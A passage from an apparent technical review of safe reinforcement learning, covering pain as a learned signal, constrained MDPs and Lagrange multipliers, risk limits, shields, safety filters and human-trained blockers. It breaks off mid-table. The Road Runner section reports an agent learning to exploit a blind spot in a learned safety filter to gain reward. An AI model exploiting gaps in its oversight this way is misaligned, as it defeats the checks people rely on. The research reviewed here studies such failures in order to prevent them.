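Worn cartilage hardly recovers, but many injuries heal, so the body needs protection for weeks rather than for life. In *Post-injury pain and behaviour*, Seymour, Crook and Chen distinguish the brief pain of being hurt from the background pain that follows, which tends to come with tiredness, low mood and anxiety. They argue that the background pain makes an animal rest, guard the wound and stay alert. Injured laboratory rodents behave normally again when given painkillers, which supports the idea that pain was suppressing their normal behaviour.

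A resting animal isn't finding food, so Seymour and colleagues expect long recoveries mainly in animals that can go hungry for a while or have companions to feed and guard them. Once any immediate danger has passed, the area around the wound also becomes more sensitive.

The clearest evidence that lingering sensitivity helps survival comes from squid. In *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk*, Crook, Dickson and colleagues (2014) exposed injured and uninjured squid to predatory fish. About 75% of uninjured squid escaped, compared with 50% of injured squid and 25% of injured squid that had received a painkiller. These are estimates that NeuroDojo (2014), a biologist's blog, took from the paper's main graph. According to *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens*, sensitised squid started to flee while the predator was further away.

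*Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* describes a similar result in a small crustacean, which sheltered more after an electric shock and fell prey to fish less often. Both experiments are about avoiding a second injury and don't show that pain helps the original injury heal.

### How does an agent find out that it has healed?

An injured animal has to decide when to stop protecting its injury, but it can't directly observe whether the injury has healed. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) models this as a choice under uncertainty. The agent is either injured or healthy, and its belief b is the probability it assigns to being injured. It can return to activity, commit to rest, probe the injury (for example, by putting weight on a broken leg) or wait.

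| Action | If injured | If healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Return to activity | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probe | −4 | 0 |
| Wait | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When b is 50%, activity is worth −150 points on average and rest is worth 0. If the agent knew its true condition, it could earn 100 in either condition. A probe loses the agent only 2 points on average and gives a fairly clear reading, so the agent keeps probing until it is sure enough to decide. This explains why people keep pressing on a bruise or bending a sore back even though it hurts.

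In the same model, an agent can keep protecting itself after an injury has healed. Mahajan and colleagues simulated an agent that had healed but was still unsure whether it was injured. When the penalty for probing while injured was 4 points, the agent usually probed, discovered that it was healthy and returned to activity. When the penalty was 16 points, it preferred to wait. Waiting gave much noisier information than probing, so the agent kept believing it was injured and rested more often. Starting with too strong a belief in the injury had a similar effect, even when the penalty was low.

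Mahajan and colleagues define background pain as the belief itself, which would make this one route to chronic pain. Their model can't establish that, because the link to pain comes from their definition and they did not fit the model to patients. They also chose the payoffs somewhat arbitrarily, and the simulated injury neither heals nor worsens during an episode.

An agent with the full memory that served Maass's floor layer so well would still have this problem. It learns how much a job hurts only by doing it, so once it has given up laying floors it never finds out whether the work has become bearable. It loses little if the damage is to cartilage, which barely heals, but after a sprain it would stay off the job permanently, even once the sprain had healed. An agent that can heal, or whose owner replaces worn parts, needs some low-risk way to test itself.

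Mahajan argues in his thesis that a fault in a robot is the same kind of hidden condition as an injury in an animal. But the injury model assumes that the agent already knows what readings to expect from a damaged body and a sound one. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* identifies this reliance on a hand-built model as an obstacle to using the idea in more complex robots. The fault detector in Mahajan's thesis instead learns its model from normal movement. A repaired robot could then try a familiar movement under a light load and compare the sensations with those it learned before the damage.

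## How does a constrained decision process differ from a penalty?

Maass's floor layer looked for the best-paid work whose felt cost stayed below a limit. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has the same form, except that a designer defines the cost and sets the limit. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

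For one cost, the definition in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) amounts to this:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward in an episode, C is the total cost, d is the budget, and E means the average over everything that happens by chance. A penalty instead merges the two totals, using a fixed price λ:

maximise E[R − λC]

Both discourage harm, but they come apart when the reward for causing harm changes.

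### Two routes and one budget

Suppose a delivery robot makes the same trip over and over. The fast route earns 10 points and injures someone in half of all trips. The slow route earns 6 and never injures anyone. The budget is 0.1 injuries per trip. (A real one would be far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.)

If the robot takes the fast route on a share q of its trips, it earns 6 + 4q points and causes 0.5q injuries per trip. The budget allows q to reach 20%, where the robot earns 6.8 points per trip.

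Under a penalty, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.5λ. The robot always takes it when λ is below 8 and never when λ is above 8. When λ is exactly 8, both routes are worth 6, so any mix of the two is equally good. No value of λ makes driving fast on one trip in five better than every other mix.

Now suppose the fast route's reward rises to 20.

| Rule | Fast route earns 10 | Fast route earns 20 |
|---|---|---|
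| Price of 8 per injury | Indifferent between the routes | Always fast, 0.5 injuries per trip |
| Price of 9 per injury | Always slow, no injuries | Always fast, 0.5 injuries per trip |
| Budget of 0.1 injuries per trip | Fast on 20% of trips, earns 6.8 | Fast on 20% of trips, earns 8.8 |

The critical penalty of 8 depends on both routes' rewards and on the injury rate, which nobody knows in advance for a real task. Ray and colleagues object to penalties because a designer cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety. If it is too low, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. A limit is often easier to justify. Maass used one in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* because mechanics supplies a threshold for cartilage, whereas he would have had to choose the size of a penalty himself.

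Ray and colleagues also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Critics reply that designers can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that someone still has to specify the cost, but point out that an agent can learn it from human judgements, just as it can learn a reward. Some developers of language models train a separate cost model this way.

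The table shows that a penalty can be safer than a budget. When the fast route earns 10, a penalty of 9 prevents every injury, while the robot with a budget injures someone on one trip in ten. Harm within the budget carries no penalty, so an agent that gains from harm will use the whole budget. A designer should therefore set the budget at a level of harm they would accept, and not treat it as a safety margin.

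### Deciding by chance

To drive fast on 20% of trips, the robot has to choose its speed at random, in effect by tossing a weighted coin. An ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that does not randomise, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Csaba Szepesvári, 2020) shows that a CMDP may not. Forbidding randomisation can reduce the reward by as much as the difference between the best policy and the worst.

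The randomness is limited, though. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that an optimal policy with M constraints needs at most M more actions than one that never randomises. With a single budget, the robot has to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

Szepesvári notes that engineers may still be unable to use a randomised policy, because it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a random decision. But requiring a fixed choice in every state makes the problem much harder to solve. Linear programming can find the best randomised policy efficiently, whereas even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

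### The price implied by a budget

Every budget has a price associated with it. To find it, mathematicians combine the reward and the budget into one expression, called the Lagrangian. For the two routes it is

L(q, λ) = 6 + 4q + λ(0.1 − 0.5q)

The weight λ is now a *Lagrange multiplier*. It lowers L when injuries exceed the budget and raises L when they stay below it. For each value of λ, the robot picks the share q that maximizes L.

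| Price λ | Best choice | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 10 |
| 4 | Always fast | 8.4 |
| 8 | Any mixture | 6.8 |
| 12 | Always slow | 7.2 |

The lowest number in the last column is 6.8, which is also what the best policy within the budget earns. When these two numbers agree, the problem has *zero duality gap*. The penalty of 8 points per injury is also the rate at which a larger budget would raise earnings, so allowing another 0.01 injuries per trip would let the robot earn another 0.08 points.

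Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the two numbers agree for CMDPs in general. Their proof describes a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and any weighted average of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable. The theorem requires rewards that stay within fixed bounds and at least one policy that stays strictly under the budget, as the slow route does here. A budget of zero injuries would not meet the second condition, because no policy can cause fewer than zero injuries.

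The theorem is useful because searching for a few penalty weights is far easier than searching directly for a policy that meets every limit. However, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a duality gap appears once the agent is uncertain how the world responds to its actions.

Even with no duality gap, the correct multiplier does not determine the right policy. With a multiplier of 8, the robot scores 6.8 whether it drives fast on every trip, on 20% of trips or on none. Szepesvári calls it a fallacy to think that finding the correct multiplier turns a CMDP into an ordinary decision problem.

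*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the hall between them. Fixed rewards for being in each room do not work. If one reward is high enough, the robot moves into that room and stays there. If both are low, it returns to the hall as often as it can. If the rewards are equal in all three places, the robot earns the same total however it divides its time.

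### Can a single reward express a limit?

This question matters beyond robotics because it bears on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems that include a budget.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a stronger version. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot rank all policies as a constraint does, except in degenerate cases: when every policy meets the limit, when no policy does better than just reaching it, or when safety and task reward rank policies identically.

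In the two-route example, the constraint favours more fast trips until they make up 20% of the total, and fewer beyond that. A single reward gives each route a fixed value, so the robot's score can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as the share of fast trips, q, increases, and can't peak at 20%.

Skalse and Abate's result depends on treating a task as a ranking of all policies. If a task is only one desired policy, and that policy is stationary and never randomises, some reward will always make it the best one. They use the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex world, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

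*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defends the hypothesis by stating which goals it covers. One requirement is *independence*, which means that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B if everything else stays the same. The paper shows that a constraint can violate this requirement, as it does for the delivery robot. If the robot must use one route for every trip, it prefers the slow route, because always driving fast breaks the budget. But if the slow route is already fixed for 80% of trips, it prefers the fast route for the remaining 20%.

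The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a budget is a coherent goal. Bowling and colleagues' objection is reasonable, because it is odd to give injuries no weight up to 0.1 per trip and then treat any more as unacceptable. If each injury is equally bad, a fixed penalty per injury describes the harm better. But a designer who doesn't know how large that penalty should be, or who has to meet a legal limit, can still have good reasons to use a budget.

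The impossibility results also apply only to fixed rewards. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no stationary reward can express a broad class of goals that includes CMDPs. Most practical methods avoid this limit by using a reward that changes during training.

### How a learned price works like pain

In *primal-dual* training, the software alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

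λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − d))

Here c is the agent's average cost over the latest round of training, and η is a step size. The multiplier rises when c exceeds the budget and falls when c is below it.

Suppose the delivery robot trains in rounds of 100 trips with η = 1. It knows both routes' rewards and injury rates, switches immediately to whichever route is better at the current penalty per injury, and takes the fast one in a tie. The penalty starts at zero, so the robot drives fast and causes 0.5 injuries per trip. That raises the penalty by 0.4 per round until it reaches 8 after 20 rounds. The routes are then tied, so the robot drives fast for one more round and the penalty rises to 8.4. It then drives slowly for four rounds while the penalty falls back to 8, and the cycle repeats. The robot now drives fast in one round out of five, which is the 20% that no fixed penalty could produce.

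Throughout training, the robot learns from r − λc, as it would with a penalty, so an injury lowers the value of whatever led to it. The designer sets the limit from outside, but during training it acts as an aversive signal whose strength, λ, depends on how much harm the robot has recently done. λ is more selective than the fear weight ω in the Pavlovian model, which rises after any surprise, including a pleasant one.

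Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a kind of memory. As long as it never hits zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the accumulated excess over the limit. The robot's multiplier is 8 because the robot exceeded the limit in 20 rounds, by 0.4 each time.

That memory normally disappears when training ends. If engineers freeze the policy after a training round in which the robot drove fast, the robot will always drive fast. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy the current penalty weight as an input and keep updating that weight after deployment. In each of 100 runs, their simulated agent spent at least the required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. Such an agent still responds only after harm has accumulated, so the method is better suited to limiting averages than to preventing harm that must never happen.

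Researchers have disagreed about whether primal-dual training converges to a good policy. Paternain and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it converges to the optimal solution under mild conditions. Szepesvári objected that the usual method, which adjusts the penalty weight more slowly than the policy, cannot work when the best policy chooses actions randomly. In his simulation of a choice between two actions, the policy kept swinging from one extreme to the other, and settled only when he adjusted the weight faster than the policy. Calvo-Fullana's team, which included Paternain, later agreed that these methods don't converge to an optimal policy in general, although their behaviour averaged over time does meet the limits.

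### Exceeding the budget while learning

In its first 20 rounds, the delivery robot makes 2,000 trips and injures about 1,000 people, when its budget allowed 200. Later rounds meet the budget on average but never offset the roughly 800 extra injuries.

If the fast route's reward then rises to 20, the penalty has to increase from 8 to 28. This takes another 50 rounds, with about 2,500 injuries against a limit of 500. The limit stays the same when the reward changes, as the table of routes showed, but the robot exceeds it until the penalty is high enough.

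Real training is slower still, because a neural network cannot switch policies immediately. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method on the problem with two rooms, the policy changed about 8,000 training rounds after the multiplier had passed the value at which it should have changed, and the deficit kept growing in the meantime.

A larger step size shortens the multiplier's first climb. With η = 10, the multiplier reaches 8 in two rounds. But a larger step size also makes the multiplier fluctuate more, and it proportionally weakens the guarantee that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove for the reward. Another option is to start with a high multiplier. With a starting value of 20, the robot would drive slowly for 120 rounds before it first tried the fast route. During those rounds it would injure nobody but earn 0.8 points less per trip than the best policy. On a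 harder task, a multiplier that high might keep the agent from learning anything.

At each update, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the budget and stay close to the current policy. The search is confined to this nearby region, called the *trust region*, because the predictions rely on data from the current policy and get worse further away from it. Ray and colleagues explain that CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so the penalty doesn't have to climb slowly from zero.

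The original paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), derives an update that guarantees both improvement and compliance with the constraint, but doesn't use it because its steps would be too small in practice. It instead solves an approximate problem, which *TRC* (2023) describes as treating reward and cost as linear near the current policy. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), this version guarantees only a worst-case limit on how far a single update can break the constraint.

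CPO can therefore exceed the budget too. If the delivery robot starts by driving fast half the time, and each update can change that share by at most 10 percentage points, it needs at least three updates to reach 20%. The robot's estimate of its injury rate can also be wrong by chance. A robot that averages 0.1 injuries per trip will often cause as few as 7 or as many as 13 in 100 trips. After causing only 7, it may conclude that it can drive fast more often without exceeding the budget.

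Ray and colleagues recommend counting this harm by reporting the average cost over all of training as well as the cost of the finished policy. After 100 rounds, the robot with the learned price would have averaged 0.18 injuries per trip, even though its recent behaviour meets the limit of 0.1.

### Assuming the worst about untried actions

Some methods try to stay within the budget from the first trip. Maass summarises them as approaching an unknown limit gradually, with optimism about reward and pessimism about the cost of anything untried. His floor layer instead assumed that untried work had a low cost, so it kept moving to work whose harm it had not yet felt.

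Suppose the delivery robot knows that the slow route is safe, but knows only that a trip on the fast route injures at most one person. A pessimistic robot assumes that every fast trip injures someone. It can then take the fast route on 10% of trips and be sure of meeting its injury budget on average. After 1,000 trips, it has taken the fast route 100 times and caused about 50 injuries, half of what the budget allows. The robot that started with a penalty of zero would have caused about 500.

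With 50 injuries in 100 fast trips, the pessimistic robot can now use a standard 95% confidence bound, which puts the injury rate at no more than about 0.62. It can therefore drive fast on 16% of trips, and that share approaches 20% as it collects more data.

This works only under strong assumptions. The robot must start with a known safe option, the harm from one trip must have a limit, and the injury rate must not change over time. Even then, a 95% bound can be wrong up to one time in twenty.

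A budget of zero is harder, because the robot could never justify a first fast trip. Some methods address this by assuming that similar situations have similar costs, often using a statistical model called a Gaussian process. A rover that has crossed a gentle slope can infer that a slightly steeper one is probably safe, and so extend its range without an accident. The assumption fails where danger begins abruptly, as it does at an electrical outlet a few centimetres from harmless wall.

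Designers can also add a margin by training with a slightly tighter limit, as *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) does. If the delivery robot trained with a limit of 0.08 instead of 0.1, it would aim to drive fast on 16% of trips and earn 6.64 points. It could then slightly exceed 0.08 without breaking the real limit. The margin wouldn't help much in the early rounds, when the penalty weight is still close to zero.

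### What the benchmarks have found

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym as a common test for researchers. It has three simulated robots: one moves as a single point, one steers with two separately driven wheels, and one has four legs. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in a cluttered space, at two levels of difficulty, for 18 environments in all. The layout changes every episode so that a robot can't memorise a route. Running into clutter adds to the cost but doesn't reduce the task reward.

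Surprisingly, methods that learn the penalty's weight did better than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the reverse of an earlier result. Experiments in the easiest environments gave quick results, but OpenAI suspected that the hardest environments were beyond the techniques of the time.

Researchers have since built other benchmarks, including Safety Gymnasium (2023). Recent work such as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites it alongside the original Safety Gym study. *CRAX* (2026) is designed to make the tests run faster, which matters because a fair comparison takes many training runs.

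The underlying difficulty remains. In the 2026 Go1 experiments by Daneshmand and colleagues, one standard CMDP algorithm finished far above its limit on falls, though it met the limit on a simpler robot. The main goal of *SGPC* (November 2026) is still stable training for methods that learn from stored experience.

### Rare disasters within an average budget

Suppose the city opens a third route that earns 9 points. It injures no one on 999 trips out of 1,000 and a hundred people on the remaining one, an average of 0.1 injuries per trip. A robot with the original budget would take this route every time, because it earns more than 6.8 points and meets the limit exactly.

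A penalty has the same weakness. If each injury subtracts a fixed amount from the robot's score, a hundred people hurt in one accident lower the score by as much as a hundred people hurt in separate accidents.

Ray and colleagues describe several other kinds of limit that researchers have proposed. A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost passes a threshold. A constraint on *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, limits the average cost among the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of trips.

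| Limit | Fast on 20% of trips, otherwise slow | Always the third route |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 0.1 injuries per trip | Allowed (0.1) | Allowed (0.1) |
| At most a 1% chance of any injury | Forbidden (10%) | Allowed (0.1%) |
| Average of 2 injuries in the worst 1% of trips | Allowed (1) | Forbidden (10) |

A chance constraint does worse here because it counts how often something goes wrong and ignores how bad it is. It rejects the route that occasionally injures one person and accepts the one that risks a disaster. To rule out the disaster, it would need a higher threshold, such as ten people hurt, and a much lower permitted probability. A CVaR limit rules out using the third route every time, and *TRC* builds such a limit into a trust-region method similar to CPO.

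A separate limit for each state prevents the robot from concentrating harm in one state. Suppose it spends nine hours a day on empty roads and one hour outside a school, making the same number of trips each hour. A daily average limit of 0.1 would let it injure someone on every trip outside the school if it injured no one elsewhere. Applying the 0.1 limit to each state prevents this, but the limit is still an average over what might happen in that state, so it doesn't exclude the third route.

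Averages can also hide differences between robots. If each robot in a fleet tosses its weighted coin only once, on its first day, and keeps to that route for good, the fleet averages 0.1 injuries per trip, but one robot in five always drives fast and averages 0.5. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* studies a stricter rule that requires the long-run average to stay within the limit with probability one. This rule would forbid tossing the coin only once but allow a new toss before every trip.

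Another remedy is to make the cost grow faster than the number of people hurt. If the cost is the square of that number, the third route averages 10 per trip and the original mixture still averages 0.1. This works when the harm comes in one event. Skalse and Abate prove that it does not work in general when harm builds up over many steps, because no ordinary reward can express aversion to risk in the total harm. The agent would also need to keep track of the harm so far.

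All of these limits depend on knowing how likely the disaster is. If the robot makes 1,000 trips on the third route, there is a 37% chance that nothing goes wrong, in which case it will record the route as harmless. After 1,000 safe trips, a pessimistic robot would conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an accident is below about 0.3% per trip. If it knew that an accident might injure a hundred people, it would allow for 0.3 injuries per trip and use the route on at most a third of its trips. But somebody would have to tell it how many people an accident might injure. A designer who knows that much may prefer to close the route altogether, which requires a shield or some other filter that blocks individual actions.

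## How do shields and action filters stop dangerous actions?

An action filter checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or changes any that could break a safety rule. This is easy when the action is obviously dangerous. Most dangers are harder to filter, because an action can be harmless in itself and still make an accident unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a filter that only forbids driving over the edge acts too late.

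### Computing a shield in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) work out beforehand which situations still leave a way to stay safe. In one of their examples, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, trying to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

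The designer first writes these rules in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. One rule is roughly "always, the level is below 100". Another requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

The designer also supplies a rough model of the tank, in which water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The model leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, which is the part the agent has to learn. A shield's model can therefore be much simpler than the agent's environment.

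Software then treats the problem as a game. The controller picks the valve setting, and an imaginary opponent picks any flows the model allows, trying to make the controller break a rule. For the tank, this game has 602 positions. The software finds every position from which the controller can avoid ever breaking a rule, whatever the opponent does. These positions form the *winning region*. While the agent is running, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in this region.

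Solving the game produces limits that nobody specified. If the tank contains 94 litres, opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second, which could bring the level to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the model allows a violation to follow. It does this even when the violation would take a very rare combination of flows. The proof covers only behaviour that the model allows. If the inflow ever reached 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, the shield would no longer guarantee anything. The game would still count as won, because no controller can plan for behaviour that its model excludes.

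In Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a simulated car with a shield learned to drive around a block without ever crashing. The car without one learned more slowly and was still crashing at the end. In a small grid world, an agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions but no shield never reached the highest score. In Seaquest, the game in which agents with intrinsic fear had kept losing lives, the shield always made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent scored about as well as before. But the shield's rules covered only when to surface, not the other ways to lose a life.

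The software computed the shields for the grids, the car and the tank in about two seconds or less. But Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) warn in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the computation grows exponentially with the number of states, which limits this kind of shield to small problems.

### Masking, replacing and correcting

A filter that can distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones can prevent the unsafe ones in several ways. Suppose a robot can drive at up to 2 m/s, but it is near a wall, where any speed above 0.5 m/s is unsafe. Its policy favours 1.5 m/s.

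| Method | What the robot does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Chooses only among speeds from 0 to 0.5 m/s | The software has to work out all the safe actions first |
| Replacement | Stops, or drives at a random safe speed | The substitute may have little to do with what the policy was trying to do |
| Projection (minimal correction) | Drives at 0.5 m/s, the nearest safe speed | The robot spends much of its time at the limit of what is safe |

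Masking is simplest when there are only a few actions. If a policy assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to left, right and forward, and left is unsafe, the mask removes left and rescales right and forward to 60% and 40%. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a less intrusive form of replacement, in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated four-rotor drone. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run ten times. All three methods prevented every violation, while ordinary agents kept breaking the rules even after their learning levelled off. On the drone task, agents using replacement earned the most reward on average.

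Projection caused more problems because it repeatedly placed the system at the edge of the safe region. This left fewer safe actions for the next step, and small rounding errors could then leave the software with no solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a suitable safety formula. Both of their tasks involve keeping a system steady, so the ranking could be different for a robot that has to travel.

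### Barrier functions and safety layers

A *control barrier function* is one such formula. It assigns each state a number, h, that is positive where the system is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is how fast h is changing, and α sets how quickly the system may use up its remaining safety margin. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from 2 m away, but only at 0.1 m/s from 20 cm away. It can get arbitrarily close to the wall but never touches it. The filter picks the action nearest to the policy's choice among those that meet the condition, and it usually changes nothing when the robot is far from the wall.

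This version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a robot with momentum, h must also account for speed, and a suitable function can be hard to find, especially around moving obstacles.

*Predictive filters* don't need such a formula because they simulate the next few moments instead. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used one on a small drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. The filter accepts an action only if the drone could then reach a region where a simple backup controller is known to keep it safe. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as possible to make that region reachable. This filtering takes more computation during flight than a barrier function does.

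Dalal and colleagues proposed a *safety layer* that needs less computation. It moves the policy's action to the nearest one that a learned model predicts will be safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that it is designed to prevent violations only at the next step. If a robot moves at 2 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, it covers 20 cm per step, so the layer would not intervene until it was 20 cm from a wall, even if the robot needed a metre to stop. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested the safety layer and constrained policy optimisation on their simulated drone, and neither learned the task.

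### A false guarantee on a wet floor

Suppose a robot is driving at 2 m/s towards the edge of a loading dock. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b is its maximum deceleration. Using an assumed b of 2 m/s², the filter calculates that the robot needs 1 m to stop. At 1.2 m from the edge, this leaves a margin of 0.2 m, so the filter lets the robot keep going.

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
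|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Distance needed to stop | 1 m | 2 m |
| Margin at 1.2 m from the edge | 0.2 m | −0.8 m |

The filter's calculation is correct for a dry floor, but on a wet floor the filter brakes too late to keep the robot from going over the edge. It brakes at full strength 1 m from the edge, and the robot still reaches the edge at 1.4 m/s.

The obvious remedy is to assume the worst floor the robot might meet. That keeps it safe on both floors, but on a dry one it has to start braking from 2 m/s twice as early as necessary. Too much caution makes a robot useless, as in Krasowski and colleagues' example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever.

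Engineers also sometimes design a filter for smaller errors than the largest they have measured. Before they tested a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far it strayed from their model. The largest error was 0.127, but a few outliers had raised that figure, so they designed the filter for errors up to 0.052. This was a sensible compromise for a small drone, but the filter had no guarantee against the larger errors they had measured.

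A filter can also test its model as it runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. If the robot on the dock had braked lightly a few metres earlier, it would have slowed less than expected, and the filter could have switched to a wet-floor model in time. The method works as long as at least one of the available models is correct.

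A shield with an accurate model can still fail if its measurements are wrong or late. If the robot's sensor reads 1.2 m when the edge is 0.9 m away, the robot cannot stop before the edge, even on a dry floor. At 2 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up its whole 0.2 m margin.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested filters on simulated robots whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points when an exact simulator predicted the results of each action. In one benchmark, the share rose from 65.7% to 91.4%, so about one episode in twelve was still unsafe even with exact predictions.

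The filter can also enforce the wrong rule. If the robot is carrying a tray of glasses, braking hard at the edge may throw them onto someone below, which a rule about edges doesn't cover. The rules families set for children who cannot feel pain can miss dangers in the same way. Engineers sometimes narrow the rule on purpose. In driving, they often prove only "legal" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable collisions caused by other drivers as failures.

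### A person as the filter

When nobody can write down a rule for which actions are dangerous, a person can watch the agent and block those actions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours per game, a researcher watched a slowed-down version and blocked any action that would cause what the team had defined as a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over the blocking.

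In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still played well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

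Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which agents have a reason to do because a well-timed death lets them replay the level and score more points. An early Blocker worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't intervene there, probably because its training data included too few examples of that position. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the new Blocker cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

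A learned filter therefore has to withstand an agent that finds its weak points through exploration. The agent can do this without understanding the filter, because it tries many actions at random and repeats those that get through and earn reward.

The human labour is a bigger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

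In Pong, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours, which is 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples. Attempts were this frequent because the agent was untrained. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of non-stop watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate is at least a year.

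A last-moment correction could prevent all of these catastrophes, but a person watching the robot on the wet dock would have had to step in earlier than seemed necessary.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) tries to reduce human labour by training a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

### What does a robot learn behind a filter?

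Suppose the robot near the wall proposes moving at 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces this to 0.5 m/s, and the robot reaches a parcel and earns 1 point. What the robot learns depends on what the software records.

| Treatment of the intervention | What the software records | What the robot may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.5 m/s earned 1 point | Driving fast at the wall works |
| Record the corrected action | 0.5 m/s earned 1 point | Driving slowly works, but nothing about 1.5 m/s |
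| Penalise it, here by 0.4 | 1.5 m/s earned 0.6 points | Driving fast is worse than driving slowly |

Ignoring interventions does no harm as long as the filter stays on, because the robot never drives at 1.5 m/s. But if the filter changes 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s all to 0.5 m/s, the robot can't tell these proposals apart.

Penalizing the robot whenever the filter intervenes gives it an aversive signal before any injury, so it can learn from near misses that the filter has made harmless. The penalty can be larger for larger corrections.

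In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor tests, penalising the agent for interventions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. Recording the corrected action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. They suggest that the replacement action is often one the policy would hardly ever choose, which is a problem for algorithms such as PPO that are designed to learn from the policy's own choices.

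### What happens when the filter comes off?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight slightly too big for its allowed space, so following the path perfectly meant leaving that space. The highest possible score was 250. They tested each policy with and without the filter.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
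|---|---|---|---|
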